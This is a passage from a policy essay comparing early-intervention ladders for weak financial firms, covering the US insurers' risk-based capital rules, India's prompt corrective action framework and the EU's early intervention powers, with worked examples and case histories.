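Penalties for false reporting have to be large enough to outweigh the chance of not being caught. If an honest report would cost a bank $10 million, and examiners catch one false report in four, the penalty must exceed $40 million. A bank with $15 million of capital can't pay that, and its owners may not expect it to survive until the penalty arrives. Begley and colleagues point out that capital is most expensive for a bank in trouble, so it gains a lot by understating risk today even if it has to hold more capital later. Penalties that fall on managers personally would probably deter more, since managers still have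 something to lose when the bank has nothing left.

Regulators can also reduce the reward for landing just above a threshold. The Federal Reserve's proposal would soften "cliff effects", the jumps in required capital when a bank's score crosses from one band to the next. A ladder could do the same by adding restrictions in smaller steps, although the decision to close a bank can't be gradual.

**Using several measures at once** makes distortion harder, because a trick that improves one ratio often leaves another unchanged. Optimistic default estimates raise the risk-based ratio but not the leverage ratio, while cutting repos at quarter-end raises only the leverage ratio. Hidden losses and backdated capital improve both, however, because capital is the numerator of both ratios. Detecting these requires a measure that doesn't depend on capital, such as brokered deposits. IndyMac's more than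 quadrupled in about seven months, and a regulator could have seen that without valuing any of its mortgages.

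## Fitting the threshold to each firm's risks: the US insurance ladder

US bank law sets the same trigger percentages for every bank, and the weights in the law's risk-based ratio mainly reflect the kinds of assets a bank holds. Insurers face a wider range of risks. A car insurer can charge too little for its policies, a life insurer can promise more interest than it will earn, and either can lose money on bonds. US insurance regulators therefore calculate each insurer's capital requirement from its own risks and tie a ladder of interventions to that requirement.

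Each state regulates its own insurers, and the state regulators agree on common rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Until the 1990s, each state generally required the same minimum capital of every insurer, whatever its size or risk. A new requirement, called risk-based capital, took effect for life insurers in 1993 and for property insurers in 1994. The NAIC's overview, *Risk-Based Capital*, traces the change to a wave of insolvencies, citing a GAO count of 176 life and health insurers that failed between 1975 and 1990, 80 percent of them after 1982.

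### Adding up risks that don't all strike together

The formula multiplies items in an insurer's accounts by factors that reflect how risky they are. *Regulatory Solvency Prediction in Property-Liability Insurance* (Cummins, Grace and Phillips, 1998) describes the original version for property insurers. The factor was zero for Treasury bonds, 10 percent for money owed by reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), 15 percent for ordinary shares, and 30 percent for bonds in or near default. An insurer whose premiums had grown by more than 10 percent a year over three years faced an extra charge. The largest charge was for reserves, the money set aside for unpaid claims. It depended on the industry's worst year in the previous ten and on the insurer's own record of underestimating claims.

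Regulators square each charge, add the squares and take the square root of the total, as statisticians do to combine independent risks. Adding the charges themselves would assume that everything goes wrong at once. The table shows the calculation for a made-up property insurer. The real formula has more categories and adds a few charges outside the square root.

| Risk | Charge, $ million | Charge squared |
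|---|---|---|
| Old claims cost more than the insurer reserved | 80 | 6,400 |
| New policies turn out to be too cheap | 40 | 1,600 |
| Investments lose value | 40 | 1,600 |
| Reinsurers and other debtors don't pay | 20 | 400 |
| Total | 180 | 10,000 |

The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the formula gives $100 million instead of $180 million. Regulators then halve this to $50 million, which is the "authorized control level", the reference point for the ladder. If the insurer has $120 million of capital, its ratio is 120/50, or 240 percent.

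The square root gives the largest risk much more weight than the others. Another $10 million of reserve risk would raise the $100 million result by about $8.2 million, but another $10 million of credit risk would raise it by only about $2.5 million. That is reasonable if the risks are independent. If they all caused losses at the same time, the authorized control level should be $90 million, and the insurer's ratio would be 133 percent, which would put it on the second rung.

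A recession could plausibly hurt investments and reinsurers at the same time. The NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital Model Governance (EX) Task Force March 24, 2026, Minutes* record a consultancy's complaint that the life formula's treatment of correlation may not adequately address economic risks.

### The four action levels

Cummins and colleagues list the four levels and what each requires. The third column applies them to the made-up insurer.

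| Level | Capital falls below this share of the authorized control level | Capital of the made-up insurer, $ million | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company action | 200% | 100 | The insurer must file a plan explaining its condition and how it will correct the problem |
| Regulatory action | 150% | 75 | The state commissioner must examine the insurer and order corrections if necessary |
| Authorized control | 100% | 50 | The commissioner may take control of the insurer, to rehabilitate or liquidate it |
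| Mandatory control | 70% | 35 | The commissioner must take control |

At the first rung the insurer has to produce a plan, but nothing on the list automatically stops its dividends or growth the way bank law does for an undercapitalized bank. The compulsory examination at 150 percent is a better idea than anything on the comparable bank rung, because it can uncover losses that the insurer hasn't reported.

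The NAIC also tries to limit the panic that a low ratio might cause. Under the preamble to the formula that the NAIC (2026) revised this summer, insurers' detailed reports are confidential, and nobody is supposed to use the ratios to rank insurers. But the main figures still appear in insurers' annual statements, and researchers can download the ratios from a commercial database.

### The trend test

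An insurer with a ratio between 200 and 300 percent also faces a trend test. If it fails, it is on the first rung and must file a plan, even though its capital is above the usual trigger. A life insurer fails if its capital has been shrinking so fast that a continued decline would become a problem. A property insurer fails if its claims and expenses have been running far above its premiums.

Suppose a life insurer has an authorized control level of $50 million and loses $30 million of capital every year.

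| End of year | Capital, $ million | Ratio | Fixed levels alone | With a trend test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 300% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | 120 | 240% | Nothing | Insurer must file a plan |
| 3 | 90 | 180% | Insurer must file a plan | The same |
| 4 | 60 | 120% | Commissioner must examine it | The same |
| 5 | 30 | 60% | Commissioner must take control | The same |

In this example, the test starts intervention a year earlier. Raising the first trigger to 300 percent would do the same, but it would also require plans from every financially sound insurer at 240 percent.

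A trend test also helps when firms are slow to admit losses. The made-up bank with hidden losses turned one sudden loss into a smooth decline by admitting it slowly, and a smooth decline is easy to spot. A rule requiring a plan after two consecutive quarterly falls of about a percentage point would have caught it after six months instead of fifteen. AI regulators could use a similar test if they had a measure that moved gradually enough.

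The test doesn't help with a firm that records no losses. It will sometimes flag an otherwise sound insurer after one bad hurricane season, but having to write a plan is a tolerable burden when the alarm is false. Because the test applies only below 300 percent, an insurer can fall quickly from 500 to 310 percent without having to explain why.

### Did the ratio predict failures?

The first serious tests of the ratio were discouraging. *Risk-Based Capital and Solvency Screening in Property-Liability Insurance* (Grace, Harrington and Klein, 1998) compared it with the NAIC's other screening tool, the Financial Analysis and Surveillance Tracking system (FAST), which combines about 30 financial ratios into a score. The NAIC keeps the scoring secret and revises it, partly because critics said insurers had learned to game an older system with published cut-offs.

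Grace and colleagues compared FAST with the capital ratio, holding constant the share of sound insurers that each wrongly flagged, and found that FAST caught more of the weak ones. They found limited evidence that using both worked better than FAST alone, so the capital ratio may still have added something. More worrying for the ladder, Cummins and colleagues report that relatively few of the insurers that later failed had ratios low enough to trigger any regulatory action.

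The comparison was somewhat unfair to risk-based capital. Grace and colleagues used a version of FAST that the NAIC had tuned to pick out insurers that failed in 1993, with some attention to failures in 1991 and 1992, and tested it on some of those same failures. Cummins and colleagues repeated the test with only the 19 ratios that had been in FAST throughout, using accounts from 1990 to 1992 to predict failures over the following three years. FAST lost some accuracy but still beat risk-based capital. Predictions improved further when they added a simulation of each insurer's cash flows over 20 years under seven economic scenarios.

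All these accounts predate the capital requirement for property insurers, so no insurer was yet managing its ratio to stay above a trigger, and no regulator was intervening because of it. The tests therefore measure fairly cleanly how well the formula identified weak insurers, but not how well it works once insurers have a reason to improve their scores.

The newest evidence covers 2011 to 2023, when the ladder was in force. The American Academy of Actuaries' *RBC Ratios and Impairment Risk* (2026) matches insurers' ratios with later "impairments", mostly cases in which a court ordered a takeover or liquidation. Across all insurers, the ratio had little relationship with impairment, but a clear relationship appeared after the Academy removed the smallest 10 percent of companies and those with extremely high ratios. The table shows its estimates for property insurers.

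| Capital ratio | Probability of impairment, 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300% | 14% | 21% | 20% | 16% |
| 400% | 7% | 12% | 13% | 12% |
| 500% | 3% | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| 700% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 1,000% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

If these numbers are roughly right, the triggers are low. A property insurer at 300 percent has about a one-in-seven chance of impairment a year ahead, yet the ladder requires nothing of it. Still, about six in seven such insurers would not become impaired, which is an argument for a mild first rung rather than harsh restrictions at that level.

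I would not rely on the exact figures, because the Academy chose its samples partly by looking for the ones in which the ratio predicted best. Regulators also can't leave out small insurers when they apply the law. When the Academy presented the work to the NAIC in March, Kaj Samsom, Vermont's insurance commissioner, called it a major flaw that the study can't measure what regulators and managers do when a ratio starts to fall. If they rescue many insurers at 180 percent, that ratio will look less dangerous than it is.

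### PHL Variable: a ladder resting on a doubtful asset

PHL Variable, a Connecticut life insurer owned by a private equity firm, had sold large policies in the 2000s to people over 70, many of whom resold them to investors. Hilton (2026) reports in *Conn. Insurance Dept. answers questions on PHL Variable's $2.2B plight* that the investors did not fund the policies as PHL had expected when it set its prices. The table combines Hilton's account with two Connecticut Insurance Department sources, *Petition for Order of Rehabilitation and Appointment of State Insurance Commissioner* (2024) and *PHL Variable Insurance Company Rehabilitation*, and with Mealey's *PHL Audit Shows $6B In Liabilities, $2.3B Negative Surplus Amid Rehabilitation* (2026).

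| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | The rating agency S&P cuts PHL from BB to CCC+ |
| End of 2019 | PHL stops selling policies and reinsures its remaining liabilities with a new subsidiary, Concord |
| End of 2020 | PHL's finances have deteriorated significantly |
| November 2021 | The department approves another restructuring, and later requires quarterly projections |
| March 2023 | The department places PHL under supervision, with its consent |
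| End of 2023 | Using its own assumptions, the department estimates PHL's capital at about −$900 million |
| May 2024 | A court places PHL in rehabilitation |
| December 2025 | The department reports that it is moving to a liquidation plan |
| June 2026 | Audited accounts show capital of −$2.294 billion |

The petition's grounds for taking over PHL were the company's "hazardous" financial condition and its board's consent, not any of the four action levels. By the department's own estimate, PHL's capital was negative by the end of 2023, and therefore below all four levels. But that estimate came from a projection, and the official accounts looked better.

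One reason was a contract under which an affiliate in the Cayman Islands promised to cover Concord's losses beyond a certain point. In 2021 a second PHL subsidiary took over the affiliate's side of the contract, so one PHL subsidiary was insuring another. According to Quartz (2026), a $450 million asset tied to the 2019 deal turned out to be worthless. NAIC rules bar insurers from counting such contracts as assets, but Connecticut had authorized an exception. The Capitol Forum reports that the department withdrew the exception only after the rehabilitation order.

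The NAIC's preamble forbids states to alter the capital formula, but Connecticut could still allow accounting that made the insurer's figures look stronger before they went into the formula.

It is hard to say how much the delay added to the losses. PHL had already stopped selling policies, and an earlier takeover would not have undone the bad ones. The pandemic raised death claims, and some of the later fall in capital came from correcting the accounts rather than from new losses. The department told Hilton that regulators have to balance early intervention against giving a troubled company the chance to recover. Still, the department's last completed full examination assessed PHL as of the end of 2017, and S&P's downgrade came almost four years before formal supervision.

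### Keeping the formula up to date

Regulators have to keep updating a formula that fits capital requirements to each firm's risks. If the formula requires too little capital for a risky asset, insurers have a reason to buy more of that asset. On June 30, 2026, regulators adopted new factors for life insurers' holdings of collateralized loan obligations, which are bundles of company loans divided into slices of different risk. The factors apply from December 31, according to Mayer Brown's *NAIC Capital Adequacy (E) Task Force Adopts Changes to Life Risk-Based Capital* (2026). June 30 is the annual deadline for changes to that year's calculation, so changes adopted later can't take effect until the following year's calculation.

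In December 2025 the NAIC adopted principles for revising the formulas, including "equal capital for equal risk". The current rules fall short of that. A life insurer holding a private bond fund can use a charge matching the fund's official risk rating, while a property insurer holding the same fund faces a flat 20 percent charge. The investment firm PineBridge, which sells such funds and would benefit from a lower charge, complained about this inconsistency in comments attached to the March minutes.

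The NAIC's consultants have since listed about 20 possible gaps in the formulas. The NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital Model Governance (EX) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* record that regulators plan to choose five to seven for work in 2027 and 2028. They are already reviewing the life formula's adjustment for correlated risks and the property formula's treatment of climate-related catastrophes. Formal standards for maintaining the models are on hold because regulators disagree about how detailed to make them. Amnon Levy, the consultant leading the work, warned in March against overdoing such standards. In Levy's opinion, similar standards for the Federal Reserve's stress tests led to tens of billions of dollars of spending on systems too cumbersome to be much use.

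## Using several triggers: India's framework for weak banks

US regulators never added the bad-loan trigger that GAO asked them to consider, but India has had one since 2002. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank and bank supervisor, took the basic design of its ladder and the name PCA from the US. An early RBI discussion paper justified the ladder with the familiar argument that rules would limit forbearance, or "hoping that problems will solve themselves".

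### Three versions of the framework

The RBI's original scheme, *Prompt Corrective Action (PCA)* (2002), had triggers for low capital, a high share of bad loans and a low return on assets (profit as a share of total assets). The RBI rewrote the scheme in the *Revised Prompt Corrective Action (PCA) Framework for Banks* (2017) and again in the *Prompt Corrective Action (PCA) Framework for Scheduled Commercial Banks* (2021), which took effect in January 2022.

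| | 2002 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital at which the ladder starts | Below 9% | Below 9% plus a buffer | Same as 2017 |
| Net bad loans at which it starts | Over 10% | 6% or more | 6% or more |
| Profit | Return on assets below 0.25% | Losses two years running | No trigger |
| Leverage ratio | No trigger | 4% or less | Below the regulatory minimum |
| If a bank crosses a threshold | RBI "will" act | PCA "would" follow | PCA "may" follow |

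The 2017 revision made the triggers more sensitive and the mandatory actions milder. In 2002 a bank with less than 9 percent capital had to limit its growth, stay out of new lines of business and avoid expensive deposits. Since 2017 the only mandatory actions on the first rung have been restricting dividends and requiring the owners to put in capital. The second rung adds limits on opening branches, and the third now adds limits on capital spending.

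All the other actions on the RBI's long list are discretionary. They include ordering a special audit, dismissing managers at some banks, forbidding new lending and arranging a merger. The 2017 version also required a bank on the second rung to set aside more for bad loans, but the 2021 version made that optional.

The change from "would" to "may" matters more than any of the numbers, because it lets the RBI decide not to put a bank on the ladder, whereas a US regulator has to restrict an undercapitalized bank.

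Leaving the framework is harder than entering it. A bank must report four consecutive quarters without a breach, including one set of audited annual accounts. The RBI must also be satisfied that the bank's profits will last, so profitability still affects whether a bank can leave.

The RBI reissued the framework on July 31, 2026, in its *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Miscellaneous) Supervisory Directions* (2026), with the 2021 thresholds unchanged. The reissue was part of a consolidation of 628 circulars into 64 sets of directions on an "as is" basis, according to the RBI's *Reserve Bank of India issues Consolidated Supervisory Directions* (2026).

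| Indicator | First threshold | Second threshold | Third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Up to 2.5 points below the requirement | More than 2.5 and up to 4 points below | More than 4 points below |
| Common equity tier 1, % of risk-weighted assets | Up to 1.625 points below the requirement | More than 1.625 and up to 3.125 points below | More than 3.125 points below |
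| Net bad loans, % of net loans | 6 to under 9 | 9 to under 12 | 12 or more |
| Tier 1 leverage ratio, % | Up to 0.5 points below the minimum | More than 0.5 and up to 1 point below | More than 1 point below |

Each capital requirement is a minimum plus a buffer. For total capital, the minimum is 9 percent and the buffer is 2.5 percent, so a bank reaches the first rung when its ratio falls below 11.5 percent. It reaches the second rung below 9 percent and the third below 7.5 percent. The RBI updated the directions on October 1, according to its list of *Master Directions*, so anyone copying these numbers should check for amendments.

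### Why bad loans can trigger action before capital falls

A bank's "net" bad loans are its bad loans minus the provisions it has already made against them. Provisions reduce capital, so the net figure measures the part of the problem that capital doesn't reflect yet. Viral Acharya, then a deputy governor of the RBI, gave this as the reason for the trigger in an October 2018 speech, *Prompt Corrective Action*. US banks provision heavily, so their capital ratios already reflect most of their expected losses, but Indian banks had long set aside much less.

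Suppose a bank has lent 1,000 billion rupees. Loans of 100 billion have gone bad and will eventually cost it 70 billion. Before it records any of this, it has capital of 140 billion and risk-weighted assets of 840 billion. The table shows three ways the bank could report its position, assuming a capital requirement of 11.5 percent.

| | All bad loans reported, 40% provisions | All bad loans reported, 70% provisions | Half the bad loans reported, 40% provisions |
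|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions, billion rupees | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| Net bad loans | 6.3% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Total capital ratio | 12.5% | 9.1% | 14.6% |
| Trigger met | Bad loans | Capital | None |

In the first column, the bank's capital looks fine, but the bad-loan trigger catches the bank while 30 billion of losses are still to come. In the second, the capital trigger catches it. A ladder with both triggers catches the bank in either case, as long as the bank admits which loans are bad.

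The third column shows the weakness, where a bank that hides half its bad loans improves both ratios at once. A profit trigger wouldn't help, because smaller provisions also raise profits. It could even discourage honesty, since a bank that moves from the first column to the second must report 30 billion less in profit.

The bad-loan trigger may matter less in future. Under RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks-Asset Classification, Provisioning and Income Recognition) Directions* (2026), Indian banks move to expected-loss provisioning in April 2027. If they set aside more for losses as a result, bad loans will reduce their capital more and raise their net bad-loan ratio less.

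### The 2015 review

In 2001 India adopted the international 90-day norm for classifying loans as bad, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Asset Quality Position of PSBs* (2017). Banks had many ways around it. Bandyopadhyay recounts in *Why Do Banks Hide Losses?* (2023) that by 2011 banks had computer systems that could have identified bad loans, but they preferred to leave the decision to staff in branches and head offices.

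The RBI's own rules let banks ease a struggling borrower's terms and still classify the loan as sound. By the time the RBI ended this forbearance in 2015, loan restructuring had increased sevenfold and bad loans had almost doubled, according to the Government of India.

That year the RBI had a dedicated team of supervisors inspect the banks' books in what it called the asset quality review. Flanagan and Purnanandam (2019) describe the method in *Why Do Banks Hide Losses?*. Inspectors read internal files, checked borrowers' public accounts and compared how different banks had classed the same borrower. Some banks had reported a loan as sound when another bank had already classed the same company as a defaulter. Others had lent borrowers new money to repay old loans. The comparison across banks is a clever test because inspectors don't need to know what a loan is worth to see that two banks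 can't both be right.

*Bank Cleanups, Capitalization, and Lending* (Chopra, Subramanian and Tantri, 2021) reports that the review doubled the share of loans that banks declared bad. Banks also had to publish the gap between their own figures and the inspectors'. They had reported combined profits of over $9 billion for 2016 and 2017, but the hidden losses cut that to about $4 billion.

Flanagan and Purnanandam used these disclosures and found that private banks hid more than state-owned banks, especially private banks with many foreign institutional shareholders. Foreign shareholding one standard deviation higher was associated with about 39 percent more underreporting among private banks, but made no difference among state-owned banks. The researchers favour the explanation that distant investors rely on published figures and reward chief executives for good ones. The result held when the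 study used only the variation in foreign ownership that came from a bank's inclusion in a popular stock index, which makes it less likely that foreign investors had just chosen banks that were worse at spotting defaults.

State-owned banks still had the bigger problem overall. *State-owned banks and credit allocation in India* (Das, Mohapatra and Nigania, 2022) found that the review raised their bad loans more than other banks'. One clean-up did not stop banks from hiding bad loans. *How Banks Use Related Firms to Hide Bad Loans* (Tantri, 2025) describes weakly capitalized banks that route new loans through companies related to the defaulting borrower, which an inspector looking only at the borrower's own account would miss.

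### Eleven state-owned banks on the ladder

By October 2018 twelve banks were under PCA, and eleven of them were state-owned. The RBI had restricted most of them since the 2017 revision. According to Acharya's speech, the eleven accounted for 18.5 percent of the country's bank loans in March 2018.

| March 2018, % | State-owned banks under PCA | Other state-owned banks | Private banks |
|---|---|---|---|
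| Total capital ratio | 10.6 | 12.0 | 16.4 |
| Gross bad loans | 20.6 | 12.3 | 4.6 |
| Net bad loans | 11.5 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Growth in lending over the year | −3.3 | 8.1 | 20.3 |

The requirement for total capital was then 10.875 percent, so the eleven banks as a group had only just reached the first rung for total capital, but they were close to the third for net bad loans. Under the US thresholds for total and tier 1 capital, the group would have counted as well capitalized, although new government money had helped its ratios. The Free Press Journal (2017) reported that IDBI Bank entered the framework in May 2017 because of bad loans and losses, and Businessworld gives the same reasons for Allahabad Bank. The extra triggers caught banks that a ladder based on capital alone would have caught only later.

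The triggers were still slow. Bad and restructured loans together had been rising faster at these banks than at others since 2011, when the lending boom of 2009–10 began to unravel. The bad-loan ratio reflected this only after the review. The RBI also works mainly from audited annual accounts, and it restricted Allahabad Bank in January 2018 after an inspection covering the year to March 2017.

The table also shows that net bad loans at the other state-owned banks came to 6.7 percent, so at least one of them must have been above the 6 percent threshold. Under the framework then in force, a breach "would" bring PCA, but as of October the RBI had not added a bank since January.

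### The 2018 dispute

The government owned most of the restricted banks and wanted them to lend. It also had officials on the board of their regulator, the RBI, and in October 2018 those officials pushed to relax PCA, according to The Quint. The Wire describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over appointments, payments regulation and the central bank's surplus capital.

Those who wanted to relax PCA argued that it starved firms of credit. Acharya replied that healthier banks were lending more than enough to make up the difference. Total bank credit outside food procurement had been growing at close to 10 percent a year or faster for several quarters. Credit to large industrial companies was weak, but many of them already had too much debt. Acharya thought credit should move to stronger banks, and that restricting weak ones would save taxpayers money.

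Two weeks later, in the speech *Great risk to nations from undermining independence of central bank*, Acharya (2018) contrasted the time horizons of governments and central banks.

Acharya had the stronger argument about PCA, but the growth figures don't settle it. A small firm whose only bank stops lending may not find another, and the national total wouldn't show that. Chopra and colleagues found that borrowers were harmed after the review. They attribute the harm to banks that were short of capital after admitting their losses, and so lent less overall but more to failing firms. According to BloombergQuint's account of the study, the government had spread its capital injections over three years. On that evidence, weak banks needed more capital sooner, and lifting the restrictions without it would have given them more room to prop up bad borrowers.

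The RBI couldn't supply the capital, and it lacked many of the powers a US regulator had. Acharya pointed out that it couldn't sell a state-owned bank or replace its managers. The effectiveness of a rung that requires the owner to put in money depends on how much power the regulator has over the owner.

### Restrictions or public money?

The government put about 635 billion rupees into the eleven banks in fiscal years 2018 and 2019, after they had come under PCA. That was almost half of what it had given them since 2005. The banks' provisions rose from under 40 percent of bad loans to around 50 percent, and their capital ratios held steady. Loss-making banks can't do both without outside money, so taxpayers paid for most of that improvement. The ban on dividends can't have saved much, because these banks had few profits to pay out.

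The fall in lending is harder to attribute. Lending at the eleven banks was already shrinking by 2016, before most were under PCA, so the review and the shortage of capital must explain part of it. PCA probably prolonged the contraction and pushed the banks towards government securities and safer loans, as intended. It may also have led the government to provide capital sooner, since the first rung requires the owner to do so. But other state-owned banks received money without being on the ladder.

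Urjit Patel, the RBI's governor, resigned in December 2018, and the RBI released five of the eleven banks in January and February 2019. New government capital had improved their ratios by then, so the timing doesn't prove that the RBI gave in. Its 2021 rule, which requires four clean quarters before release, would probably have kept them in the framework longer. Five of the eleven banks eventually merged into larger state-owned banks, three of them after their release. Central Bank of India was the last to leave the framework, in September 2022.

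### Two private banks

Yes Bank, a large private lender, was never under PCA. In March 2020 the RBI limited withdrawals, removed the board and arranged a rescue led by the State Bank of India. The bank had crossed none of the PCA thresholds in its last audited annual accounts, for the year to March 2019.

RBI inspectors had found large amounts of unreported bad loans in Yes Bank's accounts for 2016 and 2017, and in 2018 the RBI refused to give the bank's founder another three years as chief executive. The framework also allowed the RBI to impose PCA in the middle of a year. The case matches the third column of the worked example, with a regulator who had reason to suspect the bank. Another ratio from the same accounts would have added little, but a rule that put a bank on the first rung once inspectors had caught it underreporting bad loans might have restricted Yes Bank two years earlier.

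Lakshmi Vilas Bank, a smaller private lender, had been under PCA since September 2019. The PCA triggers worked, but nobody supplied enough capital, and the bank's capital ratio fell below zero. In November 2020 the RBI capped withdrawals and merged the bank into the Indian subsidiary of DBS, a Singapore bank. Depositors kept their money, but shareholders lost their entire investment.

That outcome is tolerable, but fourteen months is a long time to leave a failing bank open. The 2002 scheme called for steps to merge or liquidate a bank if its capital stayed below 3 percent for a year, though the RBI could extend the deadline. The 2017 version only identified banks on the lowest capital rung as likely candidates for such measures. Since 2021, merger has been one of several discretionary options, with no deadline.

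## Leaving the trigger to judgement: early intervention in the European Union

India fixes its thresholds and leaves the response to the regulator, while the European Union leaves most of the threshold to judgement as well. Its Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, which has applied since 2015, lets supervisors intervene in a bank that is breaking the rules or is likely to break them soon. A supervisor can judge that a breach is likely before any ratio has moved. National authorities supervise most EU banks, and the ECB supervises the largest ones in the euro area. In the first four years, most of these supervisors did not use the new powers.

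### What Articles 27 to 29 allow

Article 27 covers a bank that breaches its capital, liquidity or other requirements, or is likely to do so "in the near future", for example because its cash is running down or its bad loans are rising. The original text, *Title III Early Intervention*, requires that supervisors have certain measures "at their disposal". The table lists these measures and how often supervisors had used each one by early 2019. The counts come from a survey by the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national supervisors, in its *Report on the application of early intervention measures in the European Union* (2021).

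| What the supervisor can require | Times used |
|---|---|
| A programme and timetable for fixing the bank's problems | 17 |
| A change of business strategy | 10 |
| Action under the recovery plan, the bank's own plan for surviving a crisis | 3 |
| Replacement of unfit directors or senior managers | 3 |
| A change in the bank's legal or operational structure | 3 |
| A shareholders' meeting to consider particular decisions | 2 |
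| Information to prepare for the bank's possible failure | 2 |
| A plan to renegotiate debts with creditors | 1 |

Articles 28 and 29 allow harsher measures. If the measures in the table would not reverse the decline, Article 28 lets the supervisor remove the bank's senior management or its whole board. If that would not be enough, Article 29 lets the supervisor appoint a temporary administrator to replace the board or work alongside it. The directive's measures therefore increase in severity, but it sets no numerical thresholds for moving from one to the next.

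### From a trigger to a decision

The EBA's *Guidelines on triggers for use of early intervention measures* (2015) set out when supervisors should consider intervening. One kind of trigger is a poor score in the supervisor's regular review of a bank, on a scale from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). An overall score of 4 is a trigger, and so is an overall 3 combined with a 4 for governance, business model, capital or liquidity. The other kinds are a significant event and a marked change in an indicator the supervisor monitors, such as bad loans.

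A hypothetical bank might have total capital of 16 percent, an overall score of 3 and a 4 for governance, because nobody on the board questions the chief executive's lending. It would meet a trigger even though its capital looks excellent. Under US thresholds it would probably be well capitalized, and none of the mandatory restrictions would apply.

In the EU, breaching a trigger does not automatically lead to restrictions either. The supervisor first has to find out what caused the breach. It then judges whether the bank is actually breaking the rules or likely to, and if so, whether to use an early intervention measure, use another power or take no action. Under the guidelines, it should record its decision, including its reasons if it does not act.

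The EU can use such broad triggers only because so little follows from them automatically. If supervisors had to dismiss a bank's directors whenever it scored 4 for governance, they would have to remove the boards of some sound banks or stop giving 4s. Some supervisors told the EBA that even the existing link between scores and early intervention could make it harder to score banks properly.

### How often supervisors acted

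Of the 28 authorities that answered the survey, 9 had used early intervention and 19 had not. The most active of the nine had applied 12 measures, and four had applied only two each. Trigger breaches were far more common. The 17 authorities that kept detailed counts reported 274, and another six knew of breaches but had not counted them.

Supervisors often called these breaches false positives, meaning that on closer examination the bank did not meet the legal conditions for intervention. Seven authorities gave figures. All put the share of false positives above 60 percent, and four put it at 100 percent. Some banks had scored 4 for years without infringing any requirement. Others had so much capital that a poor score seemed not to matter, and a few breaches were data errors.

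Many of these explanations are probably right, but the label "false positive" reflects the supervisor's judgement at the time, not what happened to the bank afterwards. A supervisor inclined to wait would report many false positives too.

Supervisors also held back from early intervention even when they agreed that a bank met the conditions. In almost half of EU countries, they had at some point used their ordinary powers instead, so the low count does not mean that they did nothing. More worryingly, they also left banks alone because a parent company had promised support, new capital was on its way or a merger was planned. The US regulators in GAO's 1991 review had also waited for new capital, usually in vain.

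In a report adopted in December 2017, the European Court of Auditors found that the ECB's only systematic trigger for identifying banks in trouble was a high-risk overall score, which the ECB set once a year. The ECB said it could update scores more often, but gave the auditors no example of doing so during a crisis. The ECB had also set no thresholds for individual banks above the legal minimum, so in practice the warning often came only after a breach.

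Banks also have to report when they cross the warning levels in their own recovery plans. In more than 40 percent of cases they reported at least four weeks late, and sometimes more than six months late. ECB staff had to monitor these levels by hand, if they did so at all. Staff had the discretion to look beyond a bank's accounts when assessing it for early intervention, but they relied mainly on its reported figures and projections, even when the ECB had evidence that the figures were questionable.

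The auditors had better evidence about the ECB's written procedures than about how it handled particular banks. They asked for complete files on five troubled banks but received heavily edited documents on three, so they could not judge how well the system worked in practice.

### Why supervisors preferred their ordinary powers

An older law, the Capital Requirements Directive, already let EU supervisors demand a plan to restore compliance, restrict a bank's business or make it reduce its risks. The most common early intervention measure, a programme for fixing the bank's problems, is hard to tell apart from such a plan. When asked about the two laws, the EBA said that both sets of powers could coexist and give supervisors a wider choice. In the survey, however, supervisors mentioned the overlap more often than any other difficulty. They had to decide which law an order came under, and the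 early intervention route could involve a longer internal procedure.

The conditions were also unclear. The older law refers to a likely breach within 12 months, while Article 27 refers only to one in "the near future". ECB staff had little guidance on interpreting the conditions, and according to the European Court of Auditors, that guidance did not even specify which capital requirement counted.

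The directive gives one numerical example of a trigger, 1.5 percentage points above the bank's capital requirement, but it counts only the general minimum, not the extra capital that a supervisor can require from a particular bank. Suppose a bank has a general minimum of 8 percent and an extra requirement of 2.5 percent. It breaks the law when its capital falls below 10.5 percent, but the early intervention trigger is at 9.5 percent. The EBA pointed out that by then the supervisor might already be considering withdrawing the bank's licence.

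National procedures added delay. In some countries the bank has a right to comment before a measure takes effect, and an uncooperative bank can use legal challenges to delay it further. One country's supervisor had to issue recommendations, and then a written warning if the bank ignored them, before it could appoint an administrator.

Supervisors also feared that news of an intervention would start a run. EU market rules require a listed bank to disclose information likely to affect its share price significantly. The bank decides whether an early intervention measure meets that test. It can delay the announcement to protect financial stability, but only with the consent of the national market regulator, so a supervisor can't be sure beforehand that a measure will stay confidential. A careful supervisor will issue the same order under the older law if that sounds less alarming.

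This fear is reasonable but mostly untested. Supervisors in the vast majority of countries told the EBA that they had faced no disclosure problems, partly because they had used the measures only on very small banks with little market activity. Avoiding the measures probably makes the stigma worse, because investors who rarely hear of an early intervention will assume the bank is in desperate trouble. AI regulators would have less reason to worry, since a developer has no depositors who can withdraw their money overnight, although its investors and customers might still leave.

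### Banca Carige and Banco Popular

Banca Carige, in Genoa, is the best-known case in which the ECB used these powers. According to Legal 500, the ECB first took an early intervention measure there in 2015, because the bank did not meet its capital requirements. Late in 2018 the bank failed to raise capital it urgently needed, and most of its directors resigned soon afterwards. In early January 2019, the ECB (2019) announced that three temporary administrators and a three-member surveillance committee would take over.

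The ECB responded to the resignations at once, and it could not have foreseen the board's collapse from any capital ratio. But it had been dealing with the bank's shortage of capital for more than three years, so the intervention was not especially early. Appointing administrators was also less drastic than it sounds, since two of the three were the bank's existing chairman and chief executive, according to The Daily Herald's *ECB calls in administrators to save Italy's Carige*.

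The ECB extended the administration three times, the last time to the end of January 2020, according to Lefebvre Giuffrè's *Economic and monetary policy*. A new board took over that year. By late 2022 Carige was preparing to merge with BPER, a larger Italian bank, according to the Florence School of Banking and Finance's *ECB and ECJ row over Carige decision*.

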